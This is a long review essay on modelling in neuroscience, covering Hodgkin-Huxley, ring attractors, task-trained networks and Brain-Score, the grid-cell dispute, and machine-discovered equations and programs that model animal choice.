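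To find the rates, Hodgkin and Huxley used a voltage clamp, an amplifier that supplies whatever current is needed to hold the membrane at a chosen voltage. With V fixed, dV/dt is zero and the first term disappears, leaving only the currents carried by ions. They separated these by replacing the sodium in the surrounding seawater with choline, which cannot cross the membrane. *The crucial decade that ion channels were proven to exist* (Catacuzzeno, Michelucci and Franciolini, 2025) describes how the inward current vanished, leaving the potassium current, which Hodgkin and Huxley subtracted from the original current to get the sodium current. They repeated this at many voltages, fitted α and β at each one and drew smooth curves through the results.

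Hodgkin and Huxley then calculated what the membrane would do without the clamp, and the equations produced a spike. To find how fast it should travel, they guessed a speed and worked through the calculation by hand, trying different speeds until the voltage returned to rest instead of heading towards infinity. The calculated speed was 18.8 metres per second, compared with 21.2 measured in the same fibre. The equations also gave a firing threshold of about 6 millivolts (the experiments gave about 8), the brief period after a spike when the fibre cannot fire again, and the spike that sometimes follows when an inward current is switched off. They had not adjusted the equations to fit any of these results.

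The model's errors were also informative. The calculated spikes had peaks that were too sharp, which Hodgkin and Huxley traced to the n⁴ term because it makes the potassium conductance rise too early. They had known that a fifth or sixth power might fit better but had decided against the extra complication. As a check, they looked at a case in which n starts unusually low, so that potassium responds more slowly, and the peak was rounder. An earlier idea of theirs, that negatively charged molecules carried sodium across the membrane, gave roughly the right relation between current and voltage. It failed because it also implied a large outward current just before the inward one, and the experiments showed no sign of this.

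Hodgkin and Huxley cautioned that very different equations would probably have done just as well, and that the success of their own equations "is no evidence in favour of the mechanism" they had in mind. In Craver's terms, they had a how-possibly model.

Catacuzzeno and colleagues describe how others found the parts. If charged particles move inside the membrane, they should produce a small current. Hodgkin and Huxley looked for it, found nothing and concluded that it could hardly exceed a few percent of the sodium current. Two groups recorded it in 1973, at about 2 percent. Toxins that blocked sodium but not potassium, and a drug that blocked potassium but not sodium, suggested that the two ions use separate pathways. Erwin Neher and Bert Sakmann then recorded current switching on and off through single channels, which are proteins with a pore for ions. In 1984, a team worked out the sequence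 of the sodium channel and found four similar sections, each with a row of positive charges. Later experiments showed that these charges move outwards as the voltage rises.

Hodgkin and Huxley's picture was therefore broadly right, with some details wrong. They imagined negative particles moving inwards, which shifts charge in the same direction as positive charges moving outwards. They proposed three activating particles for the sodium channel, which has four charged sections, and estimated that about six charges had to move, while later estimates are at least ten. Their blocker corresponds to a short piece of the protein that plugs the pore from inside.

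They did all the voltage-clamp experiments in about a month in 1949. Hodgkin attributed their speed to the time they had already spent calculating what kind of system could produce a spike. "We also knew what we had to measure", he recalled. Their example supports stating a model early more than it supports sticking to it, because the final equations came from fitting curves to data after the data had ruled out the carrier theory.

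### The ring attractor

Many animals keep track of which way they are facing, even in the dark. Decades ago, theorists proposed that a ring of neurons could do this, with each neuron representing one heading and a "bump" of activity marking the current one. The bump has to stay in place without any input. In a ring attractor, nearby neurons excite one another while all of them share inhibition, which makes the bump an attractor, a pattern of activity that the network settles into.

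In a model of eight neurons arranged in a ring, each neuron represents one main compass direction. At every step, each neuron's new activity is its current activity, plus half of each neighbour's, minus a quarter of the ring's total. Negative results become 0. North starts at 2, north-east and north-west at 1, and the rest at 0. The total is 4, so every neuron loses 1 to inhibition. North gets 2 + ½ + ½ − 1 = 2. North-east gets 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. East gets ½ − 1, which becomes 0. The bump of activity sustains itself, and it would do so at any of the other seven headings, because every neuron follows the same rule.

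Suppose an experimenter forces a bump twice as strong onto the south side, with activities of 2, 4 and 2. Total activity is now 12, so every neuron loses 3. North gets 2 + 1 − 3 = 0, and its neighbours also fall to 0. South gets 4 + 2 − 3 = 3. The old bump is gone after one step and the new one settles into the usual shape, so the ring can hold only one heading.

*Coordination through Inhibition* describes a second set of connections, the shifter circuit, which moves the bump round the ring by passing excitation to one side of it. The model therefore includes a way to update heading by adding up turns, as well as a description of cells with preferred directions.

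Experimenters found that the fruit fly was a good animal for testing the model. Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman held a fly's head still under a microscope while it walked on a floating ball, and its steps moved the scene shown on an arena of LED lights around it. *Spatial Navigation and the Central Complex* describes how they imaged neurons that connect to 16 wedges of a ring-shaped part of the brain and, at certain headings, saw a bump of activity about five or six wedges wide. According to *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables*, the bump follows the fly's turns in the dark and persists when the fly stops.

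A bump that follows the fly could still be a copy of a heading calculated elsewhere in the brain. To test this, Kim, Rouault and colleagues, in *Ring attractor dynamics in the Drosophila central brain* (2017), used optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons respond to light, to create an artificial bump elsewhere on the ring. The original bump died away, and the circuit kept the new one, as in the eight-neuron example. Jayaraman called it "the clearest, cleanest example that we have of a neural ring attractor", according to the Simons Foundation's *In Fruit Fly Brain, A Ring for Navigation* (2017).

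Turner-Evans, Wegener and colleagues (2017), in *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit*, found neurons suited to act as the shifter. They respond to both heading and turning speed, and each is excited by turns in only one direction. *Neural circuit mechanisms for steering control in walking Drosophila* describes stimulating bump-shifting neurons in flies that were walking steadily in one direction. When the bump jumped, the flies typically turned to correct for it, so they evidently steer by the bump. These turns brought the bump back to its starting place in 40 percent of trials.

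*A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs* maps the connections of the fly's compass neurons and the visual and mechanical inputs that align the bump with the fly's surroundings. *Quantifying the cost of network computations to unpack structure-function relationships* (2026) uses theory to calculate the best pattern of input for updating a ring attractor. The result closely matches the fly's anatomy, in which two groups of shift neurons balance each other while the fly is still. Because the anatomy was already known, this match is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance would have been.

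Evidence from the fly also led theorists to correct the theory. They had generally assumed that a smooth compass needs many neurons, and that a small ring would stick at a few fixed headings. The fly's compass is small but surprisingly smooth, and further modelling showed that even a handful of neurons can produce a smooth compass if their connections have very precise strengths. The eight-neuron ring is just as sensitive to connection strength. If its inhibition is raised from 0.25 to 0.3 of the total, the bump fades away.

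*Attractor and integrator networks in the brain* (2021) reports that the possible activity patterns of the mammalian head-direction network, which has several thousand neurons, form a single ring, as the model predicts. But nobody had measured the connections between those neurons. In the fly, researchers knew the connections but had not yet characterised the full range of the circuit's activity.

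### The argument from compression

In *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?*, an essay in The Transmitter, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2026) argues that AI cannot simply take over neuroscience. He describes a theory as a short description that accounts for a much larger body of observations. His examples are the Hodgkin-Huxley model, which reduced the spike to four variables, and the ring attractor, which reduced the behaviour of head-direction cells to one equation. People can run such short theories in their heads, and Zador thinks this produces the feeling of understanding. An AI model can hold far more than a person can, so its theories need not be short.

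Zador does not think the feeling justifies the expense. The two main US science agencies together spend more than $50 billion a year, about 250 times the budget of the National Endowment for the Arts, and he doubts that taxpayers fund science for its beauty. If predictions alone led to good drugs, the public would probably be satisfied.

His better reason for wanting short theories is that scientists can apply them in new domains. Newton's law of gravity hardly improved on earlier predictions of planetary positions, but it also applied to falling apples and the tides. Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network on simulated orbits, and it predicted positions very accurately without learning that law. In neuroscience, Hubel and Wiesel's discovery of V1 cells that respond most to lines of a particular orientation helped inspire the convolutional networks now used in computer vision. A model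 of decision-making from psychology, in which evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold, later accounted for the steadily rising activity of single neurons in the parietal cortex.

The claim about running a theory in one's head is only partly true of Hodgkin and Huxley's equations. They wrote that it was usually impossible to tell in advance how a change to one equation would affect the solution, and they left some spikes half-calculated because the arithmetic was laborious. A person can picture the outline, in which sodium flows in quickly, potassium flows out more slowly, and the voltage rises and then falls. That is enough to make the theory intelligible, but not to work out the speed of a nerve impulse. The claim about new domains is easier to check, although Zador picks successful examples and leaves out short theories that failed to extend to new domains.

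Zador adds that producing short theories remains a human job, at least for now. Anthropic's *Teaching AI to build scientific models* (November 2026) suggests that this is changing. In it, Jakob Macke, Daniel Gedon and Stefan Wahl describe how AI is starting to alter the way scientists build and interpret models.

### Whether the method works beyond small circuits

Both successes came from unusually convenient systems. The squid's giant axon can be half a millimetre across, wide enough to insert an electrode along its length, and it has essentially two voltage-dependent currents. The fly's compass neurons are arranged in a physical ring. According to *Reverse Engineering and Robotics as Tools for Analyzing Neural Circuits*, evolved neural systems follow no general principle of simplicity, and insects are good subjects because their brains are small and genetic tools let researchers study single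 cells. Researchers have neither advantage when they study most of the human cortex.

Defenders can reply that the models apply beyond the systems they were built for. Hodgkin and Huxley expected equations of the same form to describe other tissues, with different numbers, and biologists later found that potassium channels in flies and calcium channels in muscle share the sodium channel's general plan. In *The head direction circuit of two insect species*, Pisokas, Heinze and Webb (2020) modelled the locust's compass, which is connected differently from the fly's, and found that it also works as a ring attractor, though it responds more slowly and copes better with noise. Activity patterns in mammals also form a ring, which extends the idea to a network of thousands of neurons. But heading is a single angle in all these animals, and recognising a face involves far more than one quantity.

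Critics also doubt, as Kording and colleagues do, that the brain has a short description to find. *On the encoding of natural music in computational models and human brains* discusses the "Flatland fallacy", the mistake of believing that something has few dimensions because our theories of it do. It is named after Edwin Abbott's story of a two-dimensional world. Scientists who make this mistake could keep replacing one simple model with another without getting close to an accurate one. A related worry comes from Marder's own field, where one small circuit can work properly with many different parameter settings. The music paper also warns of the opposite bias, in which people are so impressed by a network's size that they stop asking whether it needs to be so large.

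Defenders of formal models usually answer that nobody can tell in advance which parts of the brain have a short description, and that a failed model at least rules something out. The carrier theory is a good example, but Hodgkin and Huxley could rule it out because they could clamp the one variable that mattered and look for a current the theory predicted. *Remembrance of things perceived* acknowledges that the brain's diffuse, looping circuits often make such tests difficult. If a part of the brain has no short description, data-driven research will not find one either, but it could still produce good predictions, so it would not fail as completely as formal modeling.

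Attachment to a favourite model can also harm research. Rotstein and Santamaria (2022) call for more theory in *Development of theoretical frameworks in neuroscience*, but they complain that researchers sometimes treat an oversimplified model as the theory and then design only experiments that suit it. They add that most models address one problem or one dataset and are hard to combine. Newell made a similar complaint about experiments in 1973.

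Park and colleagues propose a remedy similar to Newell's: a shared model that controls a simulated body and combines recordings, behaviour, interventions and anatomy from many laboratories. The model would need very large datasets. Because models with biologically meaningful parts are hard to train at that scale, Park and colleagues suggest using black-box networks to guide them.

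## The case for treating a trained network as the model

Park and colleagues use black-box networks only as guides, but other researchers treat the network itself as the model, even if nobody can interpret its weights. They work with task-trained networks, which learn to do something an animal does, such as recognising objects in photographs. Researchers train these networks on the task alone, without neural recordings, and compare them with a brain afterwards.

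Doerig, Sommers and colleagues (2023), in *The neuroconnectionist research programme*, describe artificial networks as a language for stating falsifiable theories of the brain. To state one, a theorist chooses an architecture (the units and how they connect), an objective (the score that training improves), a set of training data, and a learning rule for adjusting the weights. Another laboratory can rebuild the network from the same choices. Two scientists who disagree about whether recognising objects requires feedback between layers can train two networks that differ only in whether they have feedback, then compare both with brain recordings. This is the kind of model testing that Kriegeskorte and Douglas want from experiments.

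Doerig and colleagues accept large networks because they want a model that takes raw images as input and can handle ordinary scenes. Such a model needs a great deal of knowledge about the world, which nobody can put in by hand and a few readable parameters cannot hold. They also don't want to copy a brain down to every molecule, since one person's brain does not explain another's.

A network's units do not match an animal's neurons one for one, which seems to violate Kaplan and Craver's mapping requirement. Cao and Yamins reply that two monkeys' neurons do not match one for one either, yet physiologists routinely compare monkeys. They propose mapping a network to a brain by the principles scientists use to map one brain to another, and conclude that some deep networks are reasonably good mechanistic models of the visual system by this standard.

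### What training is meant to explain

Cao and Yamins also require a model to be intelligible, which millions of weights are not. They look for intelligibility in optimisation, much as a biologist can explain a dolphin's shape by its need to swim fast without tracing every step of its evolution. If a network trained only to recognise objects ends up with units that respond like neurons in a monkey's visual cortex, perhaps those neurons respond as they do because recognising objects requires it.

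This inference works only if the task has few good solutions. Cao and Yamins defend that assumption with the "contravariance principle", which *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) summarises as the idea that harder tasks have fewer solutions. Many programs can tell a black square from a white one, but far fewer can recognise a thousand kinds of object from any angle. A brain and a network that can both do the harder task are therefore more likely to have found similar solutions.

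According to *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025), Yamins and colleagues made the key early finding a year after AlexNet set off the deep learning boom in 2012. They found that networks trained to recognise objects had units that responded to images much as neurons do in the inferotemporal cortex (IT), a late stage of the visual pathway that runs from V1 through V2 and V4. A network trained only to classify objects even matched these neurons better than one trained directly to predict their responses. Many researchers concluded that the need to recognise objects had shaped this part of the brain. But networks trained without object labels later matched the neurons well too, so the match alone can't show that object recognition was the objective that shaped it.

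### How researchers score a network against a brain

Brain-Score is a public leaderboard that tests networks on data from dozens of neural and behavioural experiments. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, describe several of its tests. For V4 and IT, experimenters had recorded from 88 and 168 electrodes in monkeys that were looking at 2,560 images. The researcher shows the network the same images, takes the activity u of the units in one layer, and predicts each electrode's response with a weighted sum:

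r = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + c

A regression finds the weights a and the constant c from 90 percent of the images. The researcher then predicts responses to the other 10 percent, correlates the predictions with the recordings, and repeats the procedure ten times. The final score is expressed as a fraction of the highest score possible for those data. In a separate test of behaviour, the researcher checks whether the network confuses the same objects as primates do.

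Two networks can predict a complex cell perfectly even though their units respond to different things. Suppose one network has a unit that detects bright bars and another that detects dark bars. Weighting each by 1 and adding them predicts the complex cell exactly. A second network has one unit equal to the sum of those two and one equal to their difference. Weights of 1 and 0 now give the same prediction, although neither of its units detects only one kind of bar. A high score shows that a layer contains the information needed to predict a neuron, in a form that a weighted sum can extract. It does not show that the network computes the response by the same steps as the brain, or that silencing part of each would have the same effect.

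Höfling and colleagues found that real networks are hard to tell apart in this way. They compared 47 vision networks with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scans of ten people who watched over a thousand three-second videos. fMRI measures changes in blood oxygen and averages over very many neurons. Networks with quite different designs and training tied for the best score in most brain regions. In almost all regions, the best networks predicted a person's brain activity at least as well as another person's brain activity did, so on this measure they already met a standard like Cao and Yamins's.

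Höfling and colleagues then added a harder test. Activity in one person's V1 resembles activity in some of another person's visual regions more than in others, and this profile is much the same from person to person. A layer that models V1 should have the same profile. No network matched the brain's profiles as well as another brain did, and the V-JEPA 2 family of video networks, which had the highest overall scores, did poorly in most regions. A layer that predicts every region about equally well may be useful for prediction, but it is a bad model of V1.

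*Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026) reports a result that is harder to reconcile with the optimisation argument. In some cases, a trained network and one with random weights predicted human brain responses about equally well, although they captured different parts of those responses. The training objective can't explain the prediction score in those cases.

### Whether better networks are more like brains

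If hard tasks force networks and brains towards the same solution, networks should become more brain-like as they get better at the task. Linsley and colleagues report that this held for years on Brain-Score, where networks predicted IT neurons better as their accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, rose to about 70 percent. Networks at that accuracy explained about half of the variation in the neurons' responses, but more accurate networks have since done worse.

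Linsley and colleagues checked this with another set of IT recordings and hundreds of networks from a public library. About 30 percent of the networks recognised objects as accurately as people, and four did better. Yet one of those four, EVA-02 from 2023, predicted IT neurons no better than MobileNetV3 from 2019. Among the less accurate networks, those trained on more data tended to match the brain better, but no feature of design or training that the team examined made a difference among the more accurate ones.

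These networks came from many developers and differed in many ways at once. Gokce and Schrimpf instead trained over 600 networks themselves, varying size and training data under controlled conditions. They summarised the results in two equations, where C is the amount of computation used in training:

neural score = 0.48 − 0.55 × C^(−0.16)

behavioural score = 1 − 1.4 × C^(−0.06)

Each tenfold increase in computation closes about 31 percent of the remaining gap between the neural score and its ceiling of 0.48. The behavioural score improves more slowly, closing about 13 percent of its gap each time, but its ceiling is a perfect match. Gokce and Schrimpf warn that the curves may not hold beyond the sizes they tested. Within that range, the networks' mistakes kept becoming more like those of primates after their neural scores had nearly stopped rising. Some convolutional networks also had fairly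 high neural scores before any training, which suggests that architecture accounts for part of the match usually credited to the training objective.

Other studies have found no such ceiling. *Alignment between Brains and AI* (2025) compared 594 vision networks and 36 language networks with brain recordings. More capable networks matched the brain better, and the match kept improving even near the top of the standard tests. *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026) also found that better vision networks were more like human visual cortex, as measured by fMRI. Linsley and colleagues, and Gokce and Schrimpf, used electrodes in monkeys, which pick up much finer detail than fMRI. The results may differ because networks continue to approach the brain's coarse organisation while moving away from what its neurons do, but none of these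 studies tested that explanation.

Small choices in testing can also create a trend. In *Evaluation Resolution Confounds Learning-Rule Comparisons in Model-Brain RSA of Early Visual Cortex* (2026), whether a network trained by backpropagation, the usual method, appeared to become less like V1 depended on the size of the test images. When tested on images 224 pixels wide, its score fell from 0.053 to 0.012 after one pass through the training data and had recovered only to 0.023 after forty. When tested on images 32 pixels wide, the size used in training, the same network ended with almost exactly the score it started with. Networks trained with two other learning rules lost similarity to V1 even at 32 pixels, so resolution does not explain every decline.

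The evidence therefore does not support a general rule that better networks are better models of the brain. For single neurons, where the measurements are most detailed, it currently suggests that better networks are worse models.

### Tests that change the stimulus

In a broad 2022 critique, *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision*, Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues objected that the usual benchmarks score predictions over a collection of images without manipulating anything in them, so a good score does not show which property of the images produced it. Suppose every aeroplane in the collection appears against a blue sky, and a neuron responds to the shape of aeroplanes. A network that detects only blue backgrounds would predict this neuron's responses well. Testing it on a held-out 10 percent of the photographs would not expose the mistake, because the aeroplanes in those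 also appear against blue skies. An experimenter could expose it with a picture of an aeroplane on grass.

Some experiments of this kind have found differences between networks and people. Linsley and colleagues describe one by Shimon Ullman and colleagues, who cut images down to the smallest fragment that people could still recognise. Removing a few more pixels made the object unrecognisable to people, but early networks showed no such sudden drop. The study used few images, so Linsley's group built an online game in which players mark the parts of a photograph that matter for recognising the object. They compared maps of these parts with maps of the pixels that most affected each network's decision. The network that best matched people captured about half of the variation in the human maps. Networks more accurate than that one matched people much less well, and some relied on backgrounds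 or even watermarks.

Doerig and colleagues answer critics of today's networks with an idea from the philosopher Imre Lakatos. He divided a research programme into a core of assumptions that its members do not test directly and a "belt" of hypotheses that they do test. For example, when planets strayed from the paths that Newton's laws predicted, astronomers kept the laws and looked for an unseen planet. In the same way, one network's failure counts against its architecture, objective, data or learning rule, not against using networks as models. Lakatos judged a programme by whether it kept producing correct new predictions, and Doerig and colleagues argue that their programme does.

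This is a fair defence of the programme, but it does not excuse any particular network that fails a test. It also sets a demanding standard, because a programme that only repairs each failure would be degenerating in Lakatos's terms. Linsley and colleagues offer some evidence of progress. When they trained networks to use the same parts of images as people, the networks also became better at predicting the responses of IT neurons. Researchers can meet Bowers's objection more directly with "controversial" stimuli, designed to make two networks disagree as much as possible. The animal's response then counts against at least one network.

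### The dispute over grid cells

The most detailed test of the optimisation argument concerns grid cells, each of which fires at locations that form a hexagonal pattern across the floor. These cells are in the entorhinal cortex, which sends signals to place cells in the hippocampus, each of which fires in one or a few places. Most researchers think grid cells help with path integration, or tracking position by adding up one's own movements. In 2018, two teams reported that networks trained on path integration developed grid-like units on their own. If so, the task would explain why grid cells fire in this pattern.

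In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete trained more than 11,000 networks to output the position of a simulated animal in a square arena 2.2 metres wide, given its velocity. They varied the architecture, the learning settings and the form of the output, which could be plain coordinates or the activity of simulated place cells. They counted a network as possibly having grid cells if even one unit was grid-like enough. Most networks learned to locate the animal to within 10 centimetres, but few developed grid cells.

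Grid cells appeared only when the simulated place cells had a special shape, with a peak of activity in the middle and a ring of inhibition around it. Researchers make this shape by subtracting a wide bell curve from a narrow one. A little arithmetic shows why it matters. Any pattern in space is a mixture of waves, and k measures how tightly packed a wave's ripples are. If the narrow curve has a width of 1, the wide one has a width of 2 and both have the same area, then the strength of each wave in the difference is:

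f(k) = exp(−k²/2) − exp(−2k²)

This gives 0 at k = 0, about 0.47 at k = 1 and 0.14 at k = 2. The strongest waves have k close to 1, so the shape favours one spacing, and the network learns this spacing from its training target. The narrow curve alone gives 1, 0.61 and 0.14 at the same values of k. It is strongest at k = 0, where there are no ripples, so it favours no spacing.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that the width the programmer chose for the simulated place cells set the grid's spacing. Real animals have several groups of grid cells with different spacings, but almost all of the networks had only one. When the team gave the simulated place cells varied sizes and several firing places each, as real ones have, the networks still tracked position accurately but no longer formed grids. They concluded that researchers had built the grids into the training target, and that these networks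 would probably never have predicted grid cells if nobody had known about them. They also argued that different objectives can lead to the same solution and one objective can have several solutions, so researchers cannot infer what the brain optimises from a match between network and brain.

In *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023) defended the networks. They obtained hexagonal grids in three architectures whenever the place cells had the inhibitory ring and the units' activity, like real firing rates, could not be negative. Their networks also kept track of position beyond the walls of the arena they had trained in. When the team removed the most grid-like units, the networks became much worse at path integration. The team agreed that grid cells alone do not prove that a network does path integration, since one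 of the three architectures produced grids without doing it.

Members of the same group had also replied to the 2022 critique, which they read as accusing them of hidden fine-tuning. In *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) answered that they had objected to the unrealistic target. They also disputed the reply's claim that the target's exact width hardly matters. The reply reported tests at widths from 11 to 13 centimetres, while they had tested widths from 8 to 20. They repeated their test with networks four times as large, as in the reply, and the grids still disappeared at many widths.

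Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?*, reviewed the argument and accepted points from both sides. They do not think the need for fine-tuning rules the models out, because the brain could use the right settings. They consider the target a more serious problem, since plain bell curves fit real place cells better than curves with an inhibitory ring. But path integration does explain why the grids in a real group all line up. Without it, these models produce hexagonal grids that point in different directions, and adding it aligns them. Some newer networks with different objectives even produce several groups with different spacings.

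The trained networks may still do path integration differently from the brain. Dorrell and Whittington describe two studies in which units that fired in parallel bands performed the path integration, and the networks could still do it without their grid cells. Sorscher and colleagues found the opposite in their networks. In the brain, cells that respond to both position and direction of movement appear to shift the activity along, much like the fly's shifter circuit. No study has reported a trained network that uses this mechanism.

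Networks with these problems still scored highly. Schaeffer and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that networks of this kind had predicted the activity of mouse entorhinal neurons nearly as well as other mice did, despite having few grid cells and only one grid spacing. They suspected that some networks score well because their activity varies in many independent ways, which gives the regression more patterns to combine. Sorscher and colleagues' own results support this. They generated random firing maps with the same averages and correlations as those of real rat entorhinal neurons, but no other structure. These maps predicted a rat's neurons about as well as another rat's neurons did. Reaching that level is therefore evidence only that a network's activity shares some basic statistics with the brain's.

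### Whether to train on neural data

If training on a task leaves so much undetermined, researchers could also train the network on neural recordings. Tuckute, Finzi and colleagues (2024) set out the arguments in *How to optimize neuroscience data utilization and experiment design*, after a conference session on the question. Their coauthors include Kriegeskorte and Alona Fyshe, who had argued in Boston for data over strict theory.

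One side would use only general findings from neuroscience, such as that later visual areas send signals back to earlier ones. To test whether such a finding matters, a researcher can build it into a network and see whether the network matches the brain better. General findings also don't depend on the quirks of any one dataset. But researchers may pick a feature that is only a by-product of how the brain works, and language networks predict brain activity well with little help from neuroscience.

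The other side would train on the recordings, which may contain patterns that no experimenter would have thought of. This approach has produced the best current models of the retina and V1. However, it needs large and varied data, and a network trained on still images will have trouble predicting responses to movement. Some teams combine the two approaches by training a network on a task and on neural data together. When one group adjusted a network to match recordings from macaque IT, its behaviour became more like that of primates, and it became harder to fool with altered images.

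At the session, 35 audience members and ten speakers and panellists rated these positions. The audience was more inclined than the speakers to think that neuroscience is still in its "dark ages" and needs more basic exploration before collecting data to build networks.

When a network trained only on objects predicts the responses of IT neurons, that is at least some evidence about why those neurons respond as they do. But a network trained on IT recordings should predict the responses whatever the reason for them, so evidence about the reason has to come from a test unlike the training data. Tuckute and colleagues mention one such test, in which researchers trained a language model further on one type of brain recording, then checked its predictions against another type.

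## The case for machine learning that outputs a readable model

Summerfield and Miller (2023) argue in *Computational and systems neuroscience* that any match between a task-trained network and a brain is partly luck, because nobody fitted the network to the brain. When the match is only partial, a theorist therefore has little idea what to change. They don't want to return to handcrafted models with a few parameters, since these are too simple for the datasets now available. Instead, they suggest using machine learning to search among formal models. The researcher supplies data and a range of possible models, and the search produces an equation or a short program that people can read, criticise and compare with rivals. If this works, scientists no longer have to choose between guessing the model in advance and accepting a black box.

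### Choosing the terms of an equation

In ordinary model fitting, a scientist writes the equation and a computer estimates the numbers in it, whereas in equation discovery the computer also chooses the equation. *Neural population models for EEG* describes programs that generate and test candidate equations, often tens of thousands, and keep those that best reproduce the data. A popular method called SINDy turns this search into a regression. *From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026) explains that SINDy starts with a fixed library of candidate terms and keeps only a few of them.

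Suppose x is the activity of a group of excitatory neurons and y the activity of the inhibitory neurons around them. The researcher records both, works out how fast each is changing, and offers three candidate terms:

dx/dt = a₁x + a₂y + a₃xy

dy/dt = b₁x + b₂y + b₃xy

Three moments from the recording might look like this:

| x | y | dx/dt | dy/dt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
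| 1 | 2 | 0 | −1 |

Only one set of coefficients fits all three rows, and two of the six are zero:

dx/dt = 2x − xy

dy/dt = x − y

The result is easy to read. Excitation grows when y is below 2 and shrinks when it is above 2, and inhibition follows excitation and fades without it. Real recordings are noisy, so no coefficient comes out at exactly zero. SINDy therefore drops the small ones and refits the rest, which makes the equation shorter but slightly less accurate.

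The method fails when the library lacks the right term. Suppose inhibition (y) divides the growth of excitation (x), so that dx/dt = x/(1 + y). If y stayed between 0 and 0.2 during the recording, the equation dx/dt = x − 0.83xy would fit to within 1 percent. But at y = 2, it would predict that excitation shrinks at a rate of about two-thirds of x, when it actually grows at a rate of one-third of x.

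Posner and colleagues note that most successes of this approach have come from rediscovering known equations of physical systems, and *Neural population models for EEG* calls it relatively unexplored in neuroscience. One recent use concerns neurons in mouse V1 that respond to moving stripes. The standard models describe each cell's preference with a smooth bell curve. According to *AI-Discovered Tuning Equations Explain High-Dimensional Population Codes*, such curves imply that the population's activity varies in only a few independent ways, but recordings show it varying in many. *Characterizing neuronal population geometry with AI equation discovery* reports a short new equation for single cells, found using AI, that would remove the conflict.

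### Networks with one to four units

SINDy needs measurements of every variable in the equation. Nobody can directly measure how much a monkey values each option, so models of choice have to infer these values from what the animal does. The classical approach is reinforcement learning, in which the model keeps a value for each option and moves it towards each reward received from that option.

Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, replaced the hand-written rule with a very small recurrent network. On each trial, the network takes in the animal's last choice and what followed, updates one to four internal numbers, and outputs the probability of each next choice. They compared it with more than 30 classical models.

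Two monkeys performed a reversal task, in which one of two options is rewarded more often and the better option changes without warning. Four rats performed a two-stage task, in which each choice usually leads to one of two states, and one state leads to reward more often. Seventeen mice performed a harder version of the two-stage task, in which the links between choices and states also changed. Networks with two units were enough to model the choices of the monkeys and rats, and networks with four were enough for the mice. Larger networks did no better, and every classical model did worse than a network with the same number of internal variables. The gains were sometimes small, and the networks had 40 to 80 parameters where the classical models had 2 to 10.

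A network with one internal variable is simple enough to plot in full. Ji-An and colleagues plotted the change in an animal's preference after each outcome against its current preference. An ideal reasoner who knows the reversal task would treat a failure of option A as evidence for option B. In the network fitted to a monkey, failures only moved the preference towards indifference, as in reinforcement learning. The plot also showed that the learning rate depended on how strong the preference already was, which none of the classical models allowed.

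The two-unit network revealed a different kind of forgetting. Suppose option A has a value of 0.8 and option B a value of 0.4, and choosing A brings no reward. In the classical model, A's value moves towards zero. If it moves halfway each time, it goes to 0.4 and then 0.2, so after two unrewarded choices the animal prefers B. In the network, A's value moved towards B's, which gives 0.6 and then 0.5, so the animal approaches indifference. Ji-An and colleagues added this rule to a reinforcement learning model, which then predicted the monkey's choices nearly as well as the network did. In the two-stage task, the networks showed that a reward reached by an unusual route left several animals roughly indifferent between the options, and that animals with a stronger effect did better.

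Small networks need between 500 and 3,000 trials from each subject before they outperform classical models, but people in online experiments typically complete 150 to 200. Ji-An and colleagues therefore trained a large network on everyone's choices, then trained a small one to copy the large network's probabilities for a single person. This worked on three human tasks with between 918 and 1,961 participants each. But the best fits to people needed 5 to 20 units, too many to plot, so the team had to summarise these networks with linear approximations. Networks with only two to four units still outperformed classical models with the same number of variables.

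Summerfield and Miller also mention keeping a network readable by constraining its structure during training. Kevin Miller and colleagues' "disentangled" recurrent networks are trained with a penalty for carrying information from one trial to the next. Training then shuts down any internal variable that improves the predictions by less than the penalty it adds. They fitted these networks to data from rats learning from rewards, and recovered simple models with testable predictions. The researcher still has to set the penalty low enough that the network keeps the memories the animal has, but high enough to untangle the variables.

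### Programs written by language models

A computer program can have named variables and comments, whereas a network's variables have no names, and somebody has to work out what each one does. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* introduced FunSearch, a method for problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. A language model rewrites existing programs, a separate procedure scores the results, and the best ones go back to the language model for more changes.

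Castro, Tomasev and colleagues adapted FunSearch to model choices made by three species in a reward-learning task (*Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, 2025). The programs it found beat the best existing model for each species. Many of the same researchers then built DataDIVER and tested it on five datasets (Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues, *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning*, 2026).

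Each DataDIVER program takes in the last choice, the last reward and its own memory of earlier trials, and outputs probabilities for the next choice. A standard fitting procedure sets the program's parameters, for each subject separately where there are enough data. The score is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the program gave to the subject's choices. If it gave two choices probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the score is the square root of 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.4. The search uses data from half of the subjects, and the final test uses data from the other half.

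The table gives the scores of the best-fitting programs, in percentage points, and the main mechanism the researchers found by reading the programs for each dataset.

| Subjects and task | Gain over the handcrafted model | Difference from a recurrent network | Mechanism found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans choosing among four keys for 1 to 100 points | 5.8 | −0.9 | Each reward replaces the old value of the chosen key |
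| Rats choosing between two ports | 0.50 | Not significant | Several learning systems that affect one another |
| Fruit flies choosing between two odours | 0.51 | +0.14 | A learning rate that changes with experience |
| Monkeys choosing among three images, with new ones swapped in | 0.47 | +1.0 | Separate variables for value and novelty |
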